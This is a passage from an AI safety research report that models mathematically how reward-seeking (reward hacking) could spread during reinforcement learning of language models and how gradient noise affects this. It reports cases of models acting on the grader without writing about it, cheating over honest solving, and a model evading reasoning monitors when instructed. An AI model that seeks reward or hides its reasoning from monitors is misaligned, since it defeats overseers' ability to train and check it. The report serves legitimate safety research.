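Whether reward-seeking spreads also depends on how training responds to the gap. The author of *Physics of RL* proposes a toy model of this, in which every rollout is either reward-seeking or not. In environment $e$, meaning one kind of task with its own grader, let $p_e$ be the share of rollouts that are reward-seeking. Their average reward, $a_e$, is the "reward-seeking skill", and the average reward of the rest, $b_e$, is the "local skill". The name reflects the idea that a model can do well by learning habits that work in one environment and may be useless in others. The model's expected reward is

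$$R_e=p_e a_e+(1-p_e)b_e.$$

The skill gap, $a_e-b_e$, is the reward gap in that environment.

Training changes all three quantities. The post represents each by an underlying score that a sigmoid function turns into a number between 0 and 1. If training moves every score up the gradient of expected reward, which fits the post's description, the equations are

$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{logit}p_e=\alpha_p\sum_f C^p_{ef}\,p_f(1-p_f)(a_f-b_f),$$

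$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{logit}a_e=\alpha_a\sum_f C^a_{ef}\,p_f\,a_f(1-a_f),$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{logit}b_e=\alpha_b\sum_f C^b_{ef}\,(1-p_f)\,b_f(1-b_f).$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}q=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ is the log-odds of $q$. The constants $\alpha$, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity can change. Each transfer coefficient $C_{ef}$ is the effect in environment $e$ of training in environment $f$, with $C_{ee}=1$. Because of the factor $p_f$ in the second equation, the model gets better at reward-seeking only by doing it, and $1-p_f$ plays the same role for local skill.

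With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local skill in two ways. It may start with a higher average reward and spread before local skill catches up, or it may start with no advantage but improve quickly enough to gain one. A gap measured at one checkpoint can't rule out the second possibility, so a researcher would have to measure it repeatedly. When reward-seeking starts out rare, local skill has a large advantage because it gets nearly all the practice.

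More environments can change the outcome. With $N$ identical environments and transfer $c$ between any two, the sums multiply each learnability by $1+(N-1)c$. Suppose the habit of reasoning about the grader transfers with $c=0.5$ and local skills don't transfer at all. Moving from one environment to 100 would then make the push towards reward-seeking about 50 times stronger, but the model would learn local skills at the same speed as before.

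This is the basis for the post's main prediction, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The smaller the initial share of reward-seeking rollouts, the more environments are needed for reward-seeking to dominate. The author plots the required number of environments against the initial share, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and finds a roughly straight line. The equations above give a similar result when local skills don't transfer. Dividing a small initial share by ten multiplies the required number of environments by about ten.

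The author also simulated varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. The prediction held as long as reward-seeking raised reward on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. The simulated numbers of environments mean little in themselves, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep those numbers manageable. The author says an AI model "vibe-coded" the simulation.

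The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic. They are that every rollout falls into one of two classes, that both classes can eventually earn perfect reward, that a single number represents reward-seeking in each environment, and that effects from different environments simply add up. Another is that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help rollouts that do think about it. The author thinks this last assumption is probably quite unrealistic, and notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if such improvement did help it.

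A commenter on the post points out that the model includes no penalty for having a skill, an omission that could matter in the other direction. The commenter argues that if reward-seeking in each environment depends on the same local skill that would earn the reward directly, nothing in training would favor having both. The speed argument against schemers relies on a penalty of this kind.

### Testing the model on small runs

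The author thinks that testing these equations by fitting them to an existing training run would be "hopelessly difficult", because no one could examine any single assumption carefully. That objection applies to testing the whole model, and sorting rollouts could still give the share $p_e$ and the skill gap at a given checkpoint. Sorting them couldn't easily separate learnability from transfer, though, since in a real run all the environments train the model at once.

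The author would instead build small language models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities. The first step would be to choose or adjust environments so that reasoning about reward gives an advantage in many of them, and to use supervised fine-tuning to make such reasoning common enough to appear in a short run. The next would be to train on one environment at a time, to see whether the share of reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve, whether it rises faster when skill gaps are larger, and how much reward-seeking transfers to environments left out of training. The last would be to train on groups of environments and check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller initial boost when the group is larger.

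*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles the simplest part of this plan. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. After reinforcement learning on 480 prompts marked A, the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero.

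They repeated this with 20 personas, each of which answered questions carrying any of three marks out of a possible six. Training on questions marked A, D and F led the model to almost always choose the one persona that answered all three kinds. Its closest rivals answered two of the three, so with a final accuracy of about 60%, the reward gap was roughly 0.2. These results show that reinforcement learning can pick out the higher-scoring pattern from a mixture, at least when the gap is this large and the patterns are distinct. Every answer also began with the persona's name, which made labelling trivial, but reward-seeking has no such identifier.

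### How fast a gap changes behaviour

In the same paper, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if the patterns stay fixed and training changes only their shares, the share of every pattern with less than the highest reward eventually shrinks to zero, however small the gap in reward. In this idealised setting, the size of the gap affects only how long the change takes, but a real run stops after a limited number of steps.

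The time depends on the update rule as well as the gap. Take one environment with fixed skills, and let $\Delta=a-b$ be the reward gap. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, a type's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to how far its score exceeds the average:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\Delta.$$

The log-odds therefore rise at a constant rate equal to the gap. Going from 0.1% of rollouts to 50% raises the log-odds by $\ln 999\approx6.91$. If the gap is 0.02 (an invented figure), this takes $6.91/0.02\approx345$ units of time.

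Now suppose that a single parameter $z$ sets the log-odds, and that training changes $z$ by plain policy gradient, which means moving it in proportion to the slope of expected reward. Since $R=pa+(1-p)b$ and $dp/dz=p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\frac{dR}{dz}=p(1-p)\Delta.$$

The log-odds now rise more slowly by a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 at the start. The total time is

$$T=\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\ln 999}^{0}\frac{dz}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\ln 999}^{0}\left(2+e^{z}+e^{-z}\right)dz\approx\frac{1{,}013}{0.02}\approx50{,}600.$$

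Getting from 0.1% to 1% takes about 89% of that time. The table shows the time to reach 50% from three starting shares, again with a gap of 0.02.

| Initial share of rollouts | Replicator dynamics | Policy gradient on one parameter |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 345 | 50,600 |
| 1% | 230 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 110 | 660 |

These units of time are not training steps. A higher learning rate would shorten every time in a column but wouldn't change the ratios between them. Starting from 10% instead of 0.1% makes the change about 3 times faster under replicator dynamics and about 76 times faster under the policy gradient. Halving the gap doubles the time in both. So a researcher who knows only that the gap is 0.02 can't tell whether reward-seeking will take over during a run, because that also depends on how common it is at the start and how the update rule treats rare behaviour.

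Small changes to the rule alter the answer. If each pattern has its own parameter, as in the model used by Barzdukas and colleagues, one parameter rises while the other falls, and the policy-gradient times in the table are halved. The usual form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. On a prompt where the model succeeds 2% of the time, the standard deviation is typically about 0.14, so the division makes the push about seven times stronger. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, it only doubles the push, so the same reward gap can have more effect on a hard prompt than on a moderate one.

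*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the alignment research group Geodesic, explains why rare behaviour changes slowly under a policy gradient. The update to each option is its advantage multiplied by the probability of sampling it, so an option that the model almost never tries receives almost no update. In the post's example, a model can solve 80% of tasks honestly but could get full reward on all of them by cheating. Training favours cheating if the two approaches start out equally likely, but if cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly and moves to cheating only if training continues for long enough.

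The calculation above also assumes exact averages, while real training uses a limited number of rollouts. The small run described earlier had 256 rollouts per step. If one in 1,000 rollouts were reward-seeking, fewer than a quarter of the steps would contain a reward-seeking rollout. Geodesic simulated this kind of sampling and found that chance in the first few steps could decide the result. Some starting points that led to honest solutions under the exact gradient sometimes led to cheating under sampling.

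### When the comparison misleads

Comparing rollouts on the same prompt removes differences in difficulty between prompts, but two attempts at one prompt can still turn out differently for reasons unrelated to motivation. A model may work normally until it gets stuck and only then start thinking about what the tests check. Flagged rollouts would then score lower because getting stuck both lowered the score and led to the flagged reasoning. Flagged behavior can also follow success. In the study of repeated answers, the model had already reached its answer before it began repeating it, so the repeats probably explain little of why the successful rollouts were right.

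Such a gap is also a poor predictor of what training will reinforce. Under an exact policy gradient, the update directly reinforces a piece of reasoning only to the extent that writing it raises the expected reward from that point on. Reasoning that merely accompanies success is not directly reinforced, though it may still change as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network.

A researcher could deal with this by sampling many new continuations from the point just before the model first mentions the grader. Some would mention the grader at that point and others would not, but all would share the same history. This requires extra rollouts beyond those the training run already produces.

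A harder problem is that written reasoning may not reflect what drives the action. When Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such an action without writing about the grader. The researchers add that even when the models do write about the grader, their reasoning often doesn't clearly match the final action.

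Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training.

If such errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the share of flagged rollouts that really are reward-seeking, and $v$ the share of unflagged ones that are. The measured gap is then

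$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(u-v)\,\Delta.$$

If $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.15, the researcher will measure three quarters of the true gap. But the errors may not be random. A model might be most likely to leave the grader out of its reasoning when it is cheating successfully, and the researcher would put those high-reward rollouts in the wrong group. This could reduce the measured gap much further or reverse its sign.

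The labels may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it hides its reasoning during ordinary training. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden messages within ordinary-looking text. But if a model began writing less about the grader during a run, the measured gap could change even if the true gap did not.

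Labels based on a model's internal activations could avoid some of this, and researchers can also alter those activations directly, which is called steering. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 to suppress its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that thinking about the grader was helping it to earn reward. However, a drop in reward after steering could come partly from side effects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes broader changes in a model's personality after it was steered towards the idea of an automated grader.

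### Instructing the model to seek reward

A simpler causal check is to give the same checkpoint different instructions. For each task, a researcher randomly picks half of the rollouts and adds a line telling the model to get the highest possible score from the grader. In the other half, the added line tells the model to do what the user intends. The researcher then compares the average rewards. Because the assignment is random, neither the difficulty of the task nor problems partway through a rollout can explain a consistent difference. The check takes far fewer resources than building twin models, and it works no matter how rarely the model seeks reward without being told to.

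As controls, the researcher needs to test several wordings of each instruction, to see whether the result depends on a particular phrase, and a neutral line of similar length, to see whether adding any instruction at all affects the reward. The researcher also needs to confirm that the instructions change how the model works, since a gap of zero could mean that the model ignored them.

The check measures the effect of an instruction, which may be a poor substitute for the effect of a motivation. A model told to pursue reward is following instructions, and might stop pursuing it as soon as the instructions changed. It may also be bad at pursuing reward because it has rarely practised. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, the check measures the current skill gap but not how fast that gap would change if training made reward-seeking common.

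An instruction to seek reward also reduces how much reasoning the model has to do. A schemer would have to decide by itself to seek reward, so the check leaves out much of the extra reasoning that the speed argument relies on.

Capable models may also suspect that the instruction is a test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. In one of their hand-picked transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user's preference and the grader's as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. In another, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. A researcher who looked only at the choice would count the second model as following the user's intent, although it was seeking reward.

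## Measuring gradient noise during training

A loss gap or reward gap can affect the outcome of a run only if the gradient steps are accurate enough to follow it. Researchers can measure the noise in these steps during an ordinary run, without building a second model or labelling rollouts. The usual measure is the gradient noise scale, which expresses the noise as a batch size. Engineers use it to decide how large a batch is worth the compute, and using it as evidence about slack takes some further work.

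### Deriving the noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how much a single gradient step can lower the loss when the gradient is noisy. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss at parameters $\theta$, averaged over all the data, and let $G$ be its gradient. Let $H$ be the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes from place to place. If a step moves the parameters by $-\epsilon V$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, the new loss is approximately

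$$L(\theta-\epsilon V)\approx L(\theta)-\epsilon\,G^\top V+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,V^\top H V.$$

The middle term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill. The last term is the increase due to curvature, because a step that is too long goes past the minimum, where the loss rises again.

In real training, $V$ is the average gradient over a batch of $B$ examples, which has mean $G$ and, as explained earlier, covariance $\Sigma/B$. Averaging over all possible batches gives

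$$\mathbb{E}[L]\approx L(\theta)-\epsilon|G|^2+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\left(G^\top HG+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise doesn't change the expected gain from moving downhill, since it averages to zero. It does increase the cost of curvature, since a random move in either direction goes up the side of the valley.

Choosing the learning rate that minimises this expression gives the largest improvement a single step can make:

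$$\Delta L_{\text{opt}}(B)=\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B},\qquad B_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top HG}.$$

Here $\Delta L_{\max}=|G|^4/(2G^\top HG)$ is the improvement from a step with no noise, and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale. A batch of size $B_{\text{noise}}$ achieves half of the maximum improvement, one a tenth as large achieves 9%, and one ten times as large achieves 91%. Doubling the batch size therefore nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than $B_{\text{noise}}$, but adds little when it is much larger.

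The full formula is expensive to use because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. McCandlish and colleagues simplified it by supposing that the loss curves equally in every direction, which they admit is unrealistic. $H$ then cancels and leaves

$$B_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

$B_{\text{simple}}$ is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When the batch size equals $B_{\text{simple}}$, the noise in a step's gradient is typically as long as the true gradient.

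The derivation covers one step, but it also leads to a prediction about whole runs. Suppose a run needs $S$ steps and $E$ examples to reach a given loss, and that $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ are the smallest numbers possible at any batch size. McCandlish and colleagues predict that

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1.$$

The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, the minimum amount of data divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at this batch size uses twice the minimum of each. At a tenth of this size, a run uses 1.1 times the minimum data but 11 times the minimum steps. According to the theory, the critical batch size should be about the same as the noise scale.

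### Logging it during a run

The true gradient and its variance are both unknown, but the lengths of noisy gradients reveal them. Noise makes a gradient longer on average, by an amount that depends on the batch size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|G_B|^2=|G|^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations in two unknowns, which McCandlish and colleagues solve. Let $q_1$ be the average squared length for batches of $b$ examples, and $q_n$ the average for batches $n$ times as large. Their solution then amounts to

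$$|G|^2\approx\frac{n\,q_n-q_1}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\approx\frac{n\,b\,(q_1-q_n)}{n-1}.$$

A large run already computes gradients at two batch sizes. In data-parallel training, each device computes the gradient on its own share of the batch, and the system then averages the results. The software only has to record the length of the gradient before and after this averaging, which adds almost no computation to the step.

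Suppose eight devices process 262,144 tokens each, for a total batch of about 2.1 million. If the squared length averages 0.050 on a single device and 0.015 after averaging, then $|G|^2$ is 0.010 and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is about 10,500. The noise scale is therefore about one million tokens. (The squared lengths are invented.)

Estimates from single steps are very noisy, and the estimate of $|G|^2$ can be negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore smooth the two quantities separately over many steps before dividing one by the other. Researchers can also measure the noise scale after a run, using its checkpoints. Merrill and colleagues did this with batches of 1 and 64 documents, averaging over 4,096 batches at each checkpoint.

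### How well it predicts the critical batch size

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained models at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and found the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stopped being worthwhile. Critical batch sizes ran from 20 to over ten million across tasks, and the noise scale usually predicted them to within a factor of about ten. For a small language model, the noise scale averaged 150,000 tokens and the critical batch size was 100,000. The prediction was less accurate for a one-against-one version of Dota, where the noise scale averaged 300,000 frames and the critical batch size was three million.

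In the same language model, the noise scale was only about 1,000 tokens early in training. It tends to rise because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the differences between examples remain. So later in a run, a push of a given strength relative to the whole gradient usually needs more data to overcome the noise.

Merrill and colleagues doubted that the theory holds for modern language models. The theory assumes plain gradient descent as well as equal curvature, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. They measured the critical batch size directly in OLMo models of one and seven billion parameters. They continued training from each of several checkpoints at different batch sizes for two billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the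 loss at smaller ones.

The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by "several orders of magnitude", and in the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues then used their direct measurements to train a one-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice during the run. The model reached a slightly lower loss than a small-batch run, with 43% fewer gradient steps.

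Their tolerance of 0.01 is reasonable for choosing a batch size, but it is 100 times the loss gap of 0.0001 used in the earlier examples. Two runs that count as equally good by this standard could differ in loss by far more than the gap between two motivations. Even a directly measured critical batch size is therefore a poor guide to whether training can respond to such a gap.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs. Of these, 178 trained language models with 22 million to one billion parameters, and the rest trained image classifiers and image generators. The noise scale of the language models reached about one million tokens. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss, so measurements on a small model may be informative about a larger one.

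Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale understates the critical batch size of language models, though by much less than Merrill and colleagues reported. They think part of the difference comes from how the two papers define critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues looked for the largest batch that still recovers to the same loss, while Aach and colleagues looked for the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data. For image classifiers, the noise scale overstated the critical batch size.

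The noise scale also depends heavily on the learning rate. For one language model, multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. McCandlish and colleagues had seen the same effect when they cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through a run. The noise scale rose 16-fold, then returned to roughly its original value when they restored the settings. With a lower learning rate, the model settles closer to the bottom of the loss valley, where the true gradient is smaller but the noise is about the same.

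A single noise-scale measurement therefore means little unless we know the learning rate was reasonable. The noise scale is much more stable across well-tuned runs. Aach and colleagues varied the batch size by up to a factor of 16 and found that the noise scale followed similar curves whenever the learning rate suited the batch size.

There is some evidence that the noise scale remains useful with Adam. Shuai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size*, describe a theory that treats Adam's update as depending only on the sign of each gradient component. It predicts that

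$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}}(B)=\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{\sqrt{B_{\text{noise}}/B}+\sqrt{B/B_{\text{noise}}}},$$

with a somewhat different definition of $B_{\text{noise}}$. The best learning rate should rise with batch size, peak when the batch size equals the noise scale, and then fall. Under plain gradient descent it would level off instead. In the language models of Aach and colleagues, the best learning rate did peak at batches of about 0.5 to 1 million tokens, close to the final noise scale.

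Even if the noise scale failed to predict the critical batch size, it could still be useful for studying slack, because it would correctly measure how noise compares with the true gradient, averaged over the whole network.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have larger noise scales than other kinds of training, because the environment adds its own randomness and it is hard to tell which of many actions earned the reward. They measured average noise scales of 1,000 to 20,000 frames on Atari games and 24 million frames on the full five-against-five version of Dota.

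No published work appears to report the noise scale for reinforcement learning of a language model. The closest evidence is in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, by Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026). They trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems with GRPO, using seven batch sizes from 64 to 4,096 prompts with 8 responses per prompt, and recorded the typical length of the gradient. When noise dominates, this length falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, so each doubling multiplies it by 0.707. The length fell almost this fast up to 1,024 prompts, but doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied it by 0.823.

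These figures allow a rough estimate that Li and colleagues don't make themselves. Let $r$ be the noise scale divided by the batch size at 2,048 prompts. The formula for the squared length of a noisy gradient then gives

$$\frac{1+r/2}{1+r}=0.823^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx1.8.$$

A batch of 2,048 prompts contains 16,384 responses, so the noise scale would be about 30,000 responses. At that noise scale, the gradient at 1,024 prompts should be 0.28 times as long as at 64 prompts, which is close to the 0.27 implied by the trend that Li and colleagues fitted. However, the estimate treats median gradient lengths from separate runs as though they came from a single model, and the runs used different learning rates.

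The same calculation works badly on their second set of runs, which used one of Tencent's own models and PPO, a method that trains another network to predict rewards. The calculation gives a noise scale of about 1,200 responses. If that were right, the gradient would have started shrinking more slowly well before the batch reached 2,048 responses, but it didn't. The figure of 30,000 is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one model on one kind of task.

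It can still be compared with pre-training. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derived an approximation for how closely a noisy update points in the direction of the true gradient. For an unbiased estimate with noise scale $B_{\text{simple}}$, the expected cosine of the angle between them is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+B_{\text{simple}}/B}}.$$

The cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With a noise scale of one million tokens, a pre-training batch of 2.1 million tokens gives a cosine of about 0.82. With a noise scale of 30,000 responses, the 768 rollouts in each step of the OLMo 2 run described earlier would give about 0.16. These figures fit Carlsmith's guess that pre-training has less slack than reinforcement learning, but they come from different models and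 don't measure the size of the loss gaps.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale of GRPO directly, but only in small simulated control tasks. When they lengthened each attempt from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 attempts for balancing a pendulum, and from 144 to 4,032 for making a two-legged robot run. They also proved that an upper limit on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions, provided the total reward stays within fixed limits and the true gradient doesn't shrink. In a language model every token is an action, so training on long tasks may be especially noisy.

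The noise also depends on how rollouts are divided among prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that, for a fixed total number of rollouts, eight per prompt gave noisier gradients than fewer rollouts on each of more prompts. The difference was larger when training covered several subjects. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found similar gradient lengths with 8 and 16 responses per prompt when the total was the same. A noise scale measured in rollouts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many came from each prompt.

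Results from one kind of reinforcement learning may not carry over to another either. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that the noise scale had little correlation with the best batch size in methods that learn to predict future reward and choose actions accordingly.

### The noise in one direction

The noise scale is a single number for all directions in parameter space, most of which have nothing to do with motivation. But slack depends on the direction that separates one motivation from another, and McCandlish and colleagues warn that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales.

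A simple calculation, new to this report, gives a version of the noise scale for a single direction. Let $d$ be a unit vector that points from model A to model B, such as the normalized difference between the parameters of two twin models. Suppose that training uses plain gradient descent and that $G$ and $\Sigma$ stay fixed.

In each step, the true gradient moves the parameters along $d$ by $\epsilon|G\cdot d|$, always the same way. The noise also moves them along $d$, by a random amount with variance $\epsilon^2 d^\top\Sigma d/B$. Over $T$ steps these add up in proportion to $T$ and $\sqrt T$, as before:

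$$\text{drift}=\epsilon T\,|G\cdot d|,\qquad \text{random movement}=\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{T\,d^\top\Sigma d}{B}}.$$

The number of examples seen is $TB$, and the drift is the larger of the two once

$$TB>N_d=\frac{d^\top\Sigma d}{(G\cdot d)^2}.$$

The learning rate cancels, and the batch size matters only through the total number of examples. Under these assumptions, larger batches don't make training more sensitive to a gap for a fixed amount of data, because many steps with small batches average out the noise as well as a few steps with large ones. This weakens the argument that pre-training must have less slack because its batches are larger. The total amount of data matters more, as does how much information each example provides about the direction in question.

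Suppose $d$ carries one thousandth of the gradient's length and one ten-thousandth of the noise variance. Then

$$N_d=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/10^4}{|G|^2/10^6}=100\,B_{\text{simple}}.$$

If the noise scale is one million tokens, the threshold is 100 million tokens. The small pre-training run described earlier would reach that threshold after about 48 steps. By the end of its 200 billion tokens, the drift would be about 45 times as large as the random movement.

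In reinforcement learning, with the same shares and a noise scale of 30,000 rollouts, the threshold would be three million rollouts. The OLMo 2 run had only about two million in total, so the drift would still be slightly smaller than the random movement when the run ended. But a disposition that makes a large difference to reward might carry a larger share of the gradient. If that share were one hundredth, the threshold would be 30,000 rollouts, or 39 steps.

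The table shows how the threshold depends on the two shares, with a noise scale of one million tokens.

| Share of gradient's length along $d$ | Share of noise variance along $d$ | $N_d$ as a multiple of $B_{\text{simple}}$ | $N_d$ in tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 1 million |
| 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | 100 | 100 million |
| 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 1/100,000 | 1/10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |

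A share of one thousandth is not especially small, since a random direction in a model with a billion parameters typically carries about 1/32,000 of the gradient's length. It also carries about one billionth of the noise variance, so its threshold is roughly the simple noise scale. A direction that separates two motivations may be far from typical. If moving along it makes the model better on many examples and worse on many others, the direction could carry a lot of noise and very little net gradient.

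Nobody knows these shares for any real pair of motivations, but they are not hard to measure once a researcher has $d$. At a fixed checkpoint, the researcher computes the gradient on many batches without updating the model and records each gradient's component along $d$. The average of these components estimates $G\cdot d$, and their variance multiplied by the batch size estimates $d^\top\Sigma d$.

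After $N$ examples, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d/N}$. This equals the push when $N=N_d$, so the push reaches two standard errors after $4N_d$ examples, or 400 million tokens in the worked case. Detecting the push therefore takes roughly as much data as training takes to respond to it. This need not hold when comparing the losses of two finished models.

In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, the method would have nothing to measure. If every model on the line between the two motivations behaves identically on every training example, each example's gradient along $d$ is zero, so the data produce neither a push nor noise in that direction. Other influences then determine which motivation the model ends up with.

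### Where the calculation fails

Real training breaks all the assumptions behind $N_d$, and some of the failures would change the answer a great deal.

One problem is curvature. The calculation treats the path from A to B as an even slope, on which random movement can build up forever. In a valley, the sides push the model back towards the bottom. McCandlish and colleagues discuss a toy model in which plain gradient descent eventually wanders around the bottom of such a valley in a bell-shaped cloud. Suppose $d$ is one of the valley's natural axes (an eigenvector of $H$), and model A lies on this axis with a loss $\Delta$ above the model at the bottom. Their toy model then implies that the run is less likely to be near A than near the bottom by a factor of

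$$e^{-\Delta/\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{\epsilon\,d^\top\Sigma d}{2B}.$$

This comes closer to a direct measure of slack because the loss gap and the noise are in the same units. If $\tau$ is 0.001 nats, a model with a loss gap of 0.0001 is 90% as likely as the model with the lowest loss. A model with a gap of 0.01 is about 22,000 times less likely than the model with the lowest loss. The learning rate and batch size no longer cancel, and larger batches reduce slack if the learning rate stays the same.

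Many developers lower the learning rate during a run, which also reduces $\tau$. In the language-model runs of Aach and colleagues, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. If nothing else changed, the model with a gap of 0.0001 would go from being 90% as likely to 37% as likely. But the parameters need on the order of $1/(\epsilon h)$ steps to settle, where $h$ is the curvature along $d$. In a nearly flat direction, the run may end long before the lower learning rate has had its full effect.

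Adaptive optimisers cause another problem. Adam takes relatively larger steps in parameters whose gradients have been small, so the direction it moves in can differ greatly from the raw gradient. If $P$ is the matrix of these rescaling factors, and it changes slowly, the threshold becomes

$$N_d=\frac{d^\top P\Sigma P d}{(d^\top P G)^2}.$$

A direction with a tiny share of the raw gradient could have a much larger share of Adam's update. Calculating its share of the update requires the optimiser's running averages as well as the gradients. Aach and colleagues measured the gradients before the optimiser rescaled them and didn't save the running averages, so this share can't be calculated from their data. McCandlish and colleagues tried calculating the ordinary noise scale from rescaled gradients and got mixed results.

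The gradient also changes as the model learns. A disposition might lower the loss early in training, when the model is weak, and raise it later. The push along $d$ would then reverse, so a measurement at one checkpoint would be misleading about the whole run.

In reinforcement learning, the push also depends on how often the model shows the disposition. The earlier calculation with a single parameter and a reward gap of 0.02 provides an example. If each rollout has about a 50% chance of success and $p$ is the share that are reward-seeking, the threshold is approximately

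$$N_d\approx\frac{0.25}{p(1-p)\,(0.02)^2}.$$

This is about 626,000 rollouts when 0.1% of them are reward-seeking, but only 2,500 when half are. An early measurement could therefore make the push look too weak to overcome the noise, even though the push would become much stronger if the disposition happened to spread.

Finally, the loss might rise along the straight line from A to B even if B has the lower loss, so that the gradient at A points away from B. A researcher can check for this by mixing the two models' parameters in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If the loss is higher in the middle than at both ends, $d$ would be the wrong direction to measure at A.

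Many different sets of parameters could also produce the same motivation, in which case there is no single direction from A to B. Instilling A and B separately several times from the same checkpoint would help to test this. If the differences between A and B point in similar directions across the resulting pairs, it makes sense to measure the noise along their average. If the differences are nearly at right angles, a result for one pair may not apply to another.

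## Retraining with different random seeds

Gradient noise helps predict how well training could respond to a gap, while retraining shows how much the outcome actually varies. A researcher runs the same recipe several times with different seeds, then compares the final losses and dispositions of the finished models.

The first comparison gives the standard deviation of loss across runs. If that is 0.002 nats and the true gap between two kinds of model is 0.0005 nats, comparing one run of each kind will put the wrong one ahead about 43% of the time.

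The models' dispositions show more directly what training leaves undetermined. Suppose ten runs end with nearly the same loss, but six of the models reason about how to please the grader and four don't. Whether a model reasons this way then depends on the random seed, and the researcher can know this without measuring any loss gap.

### How many runs a comparison needs

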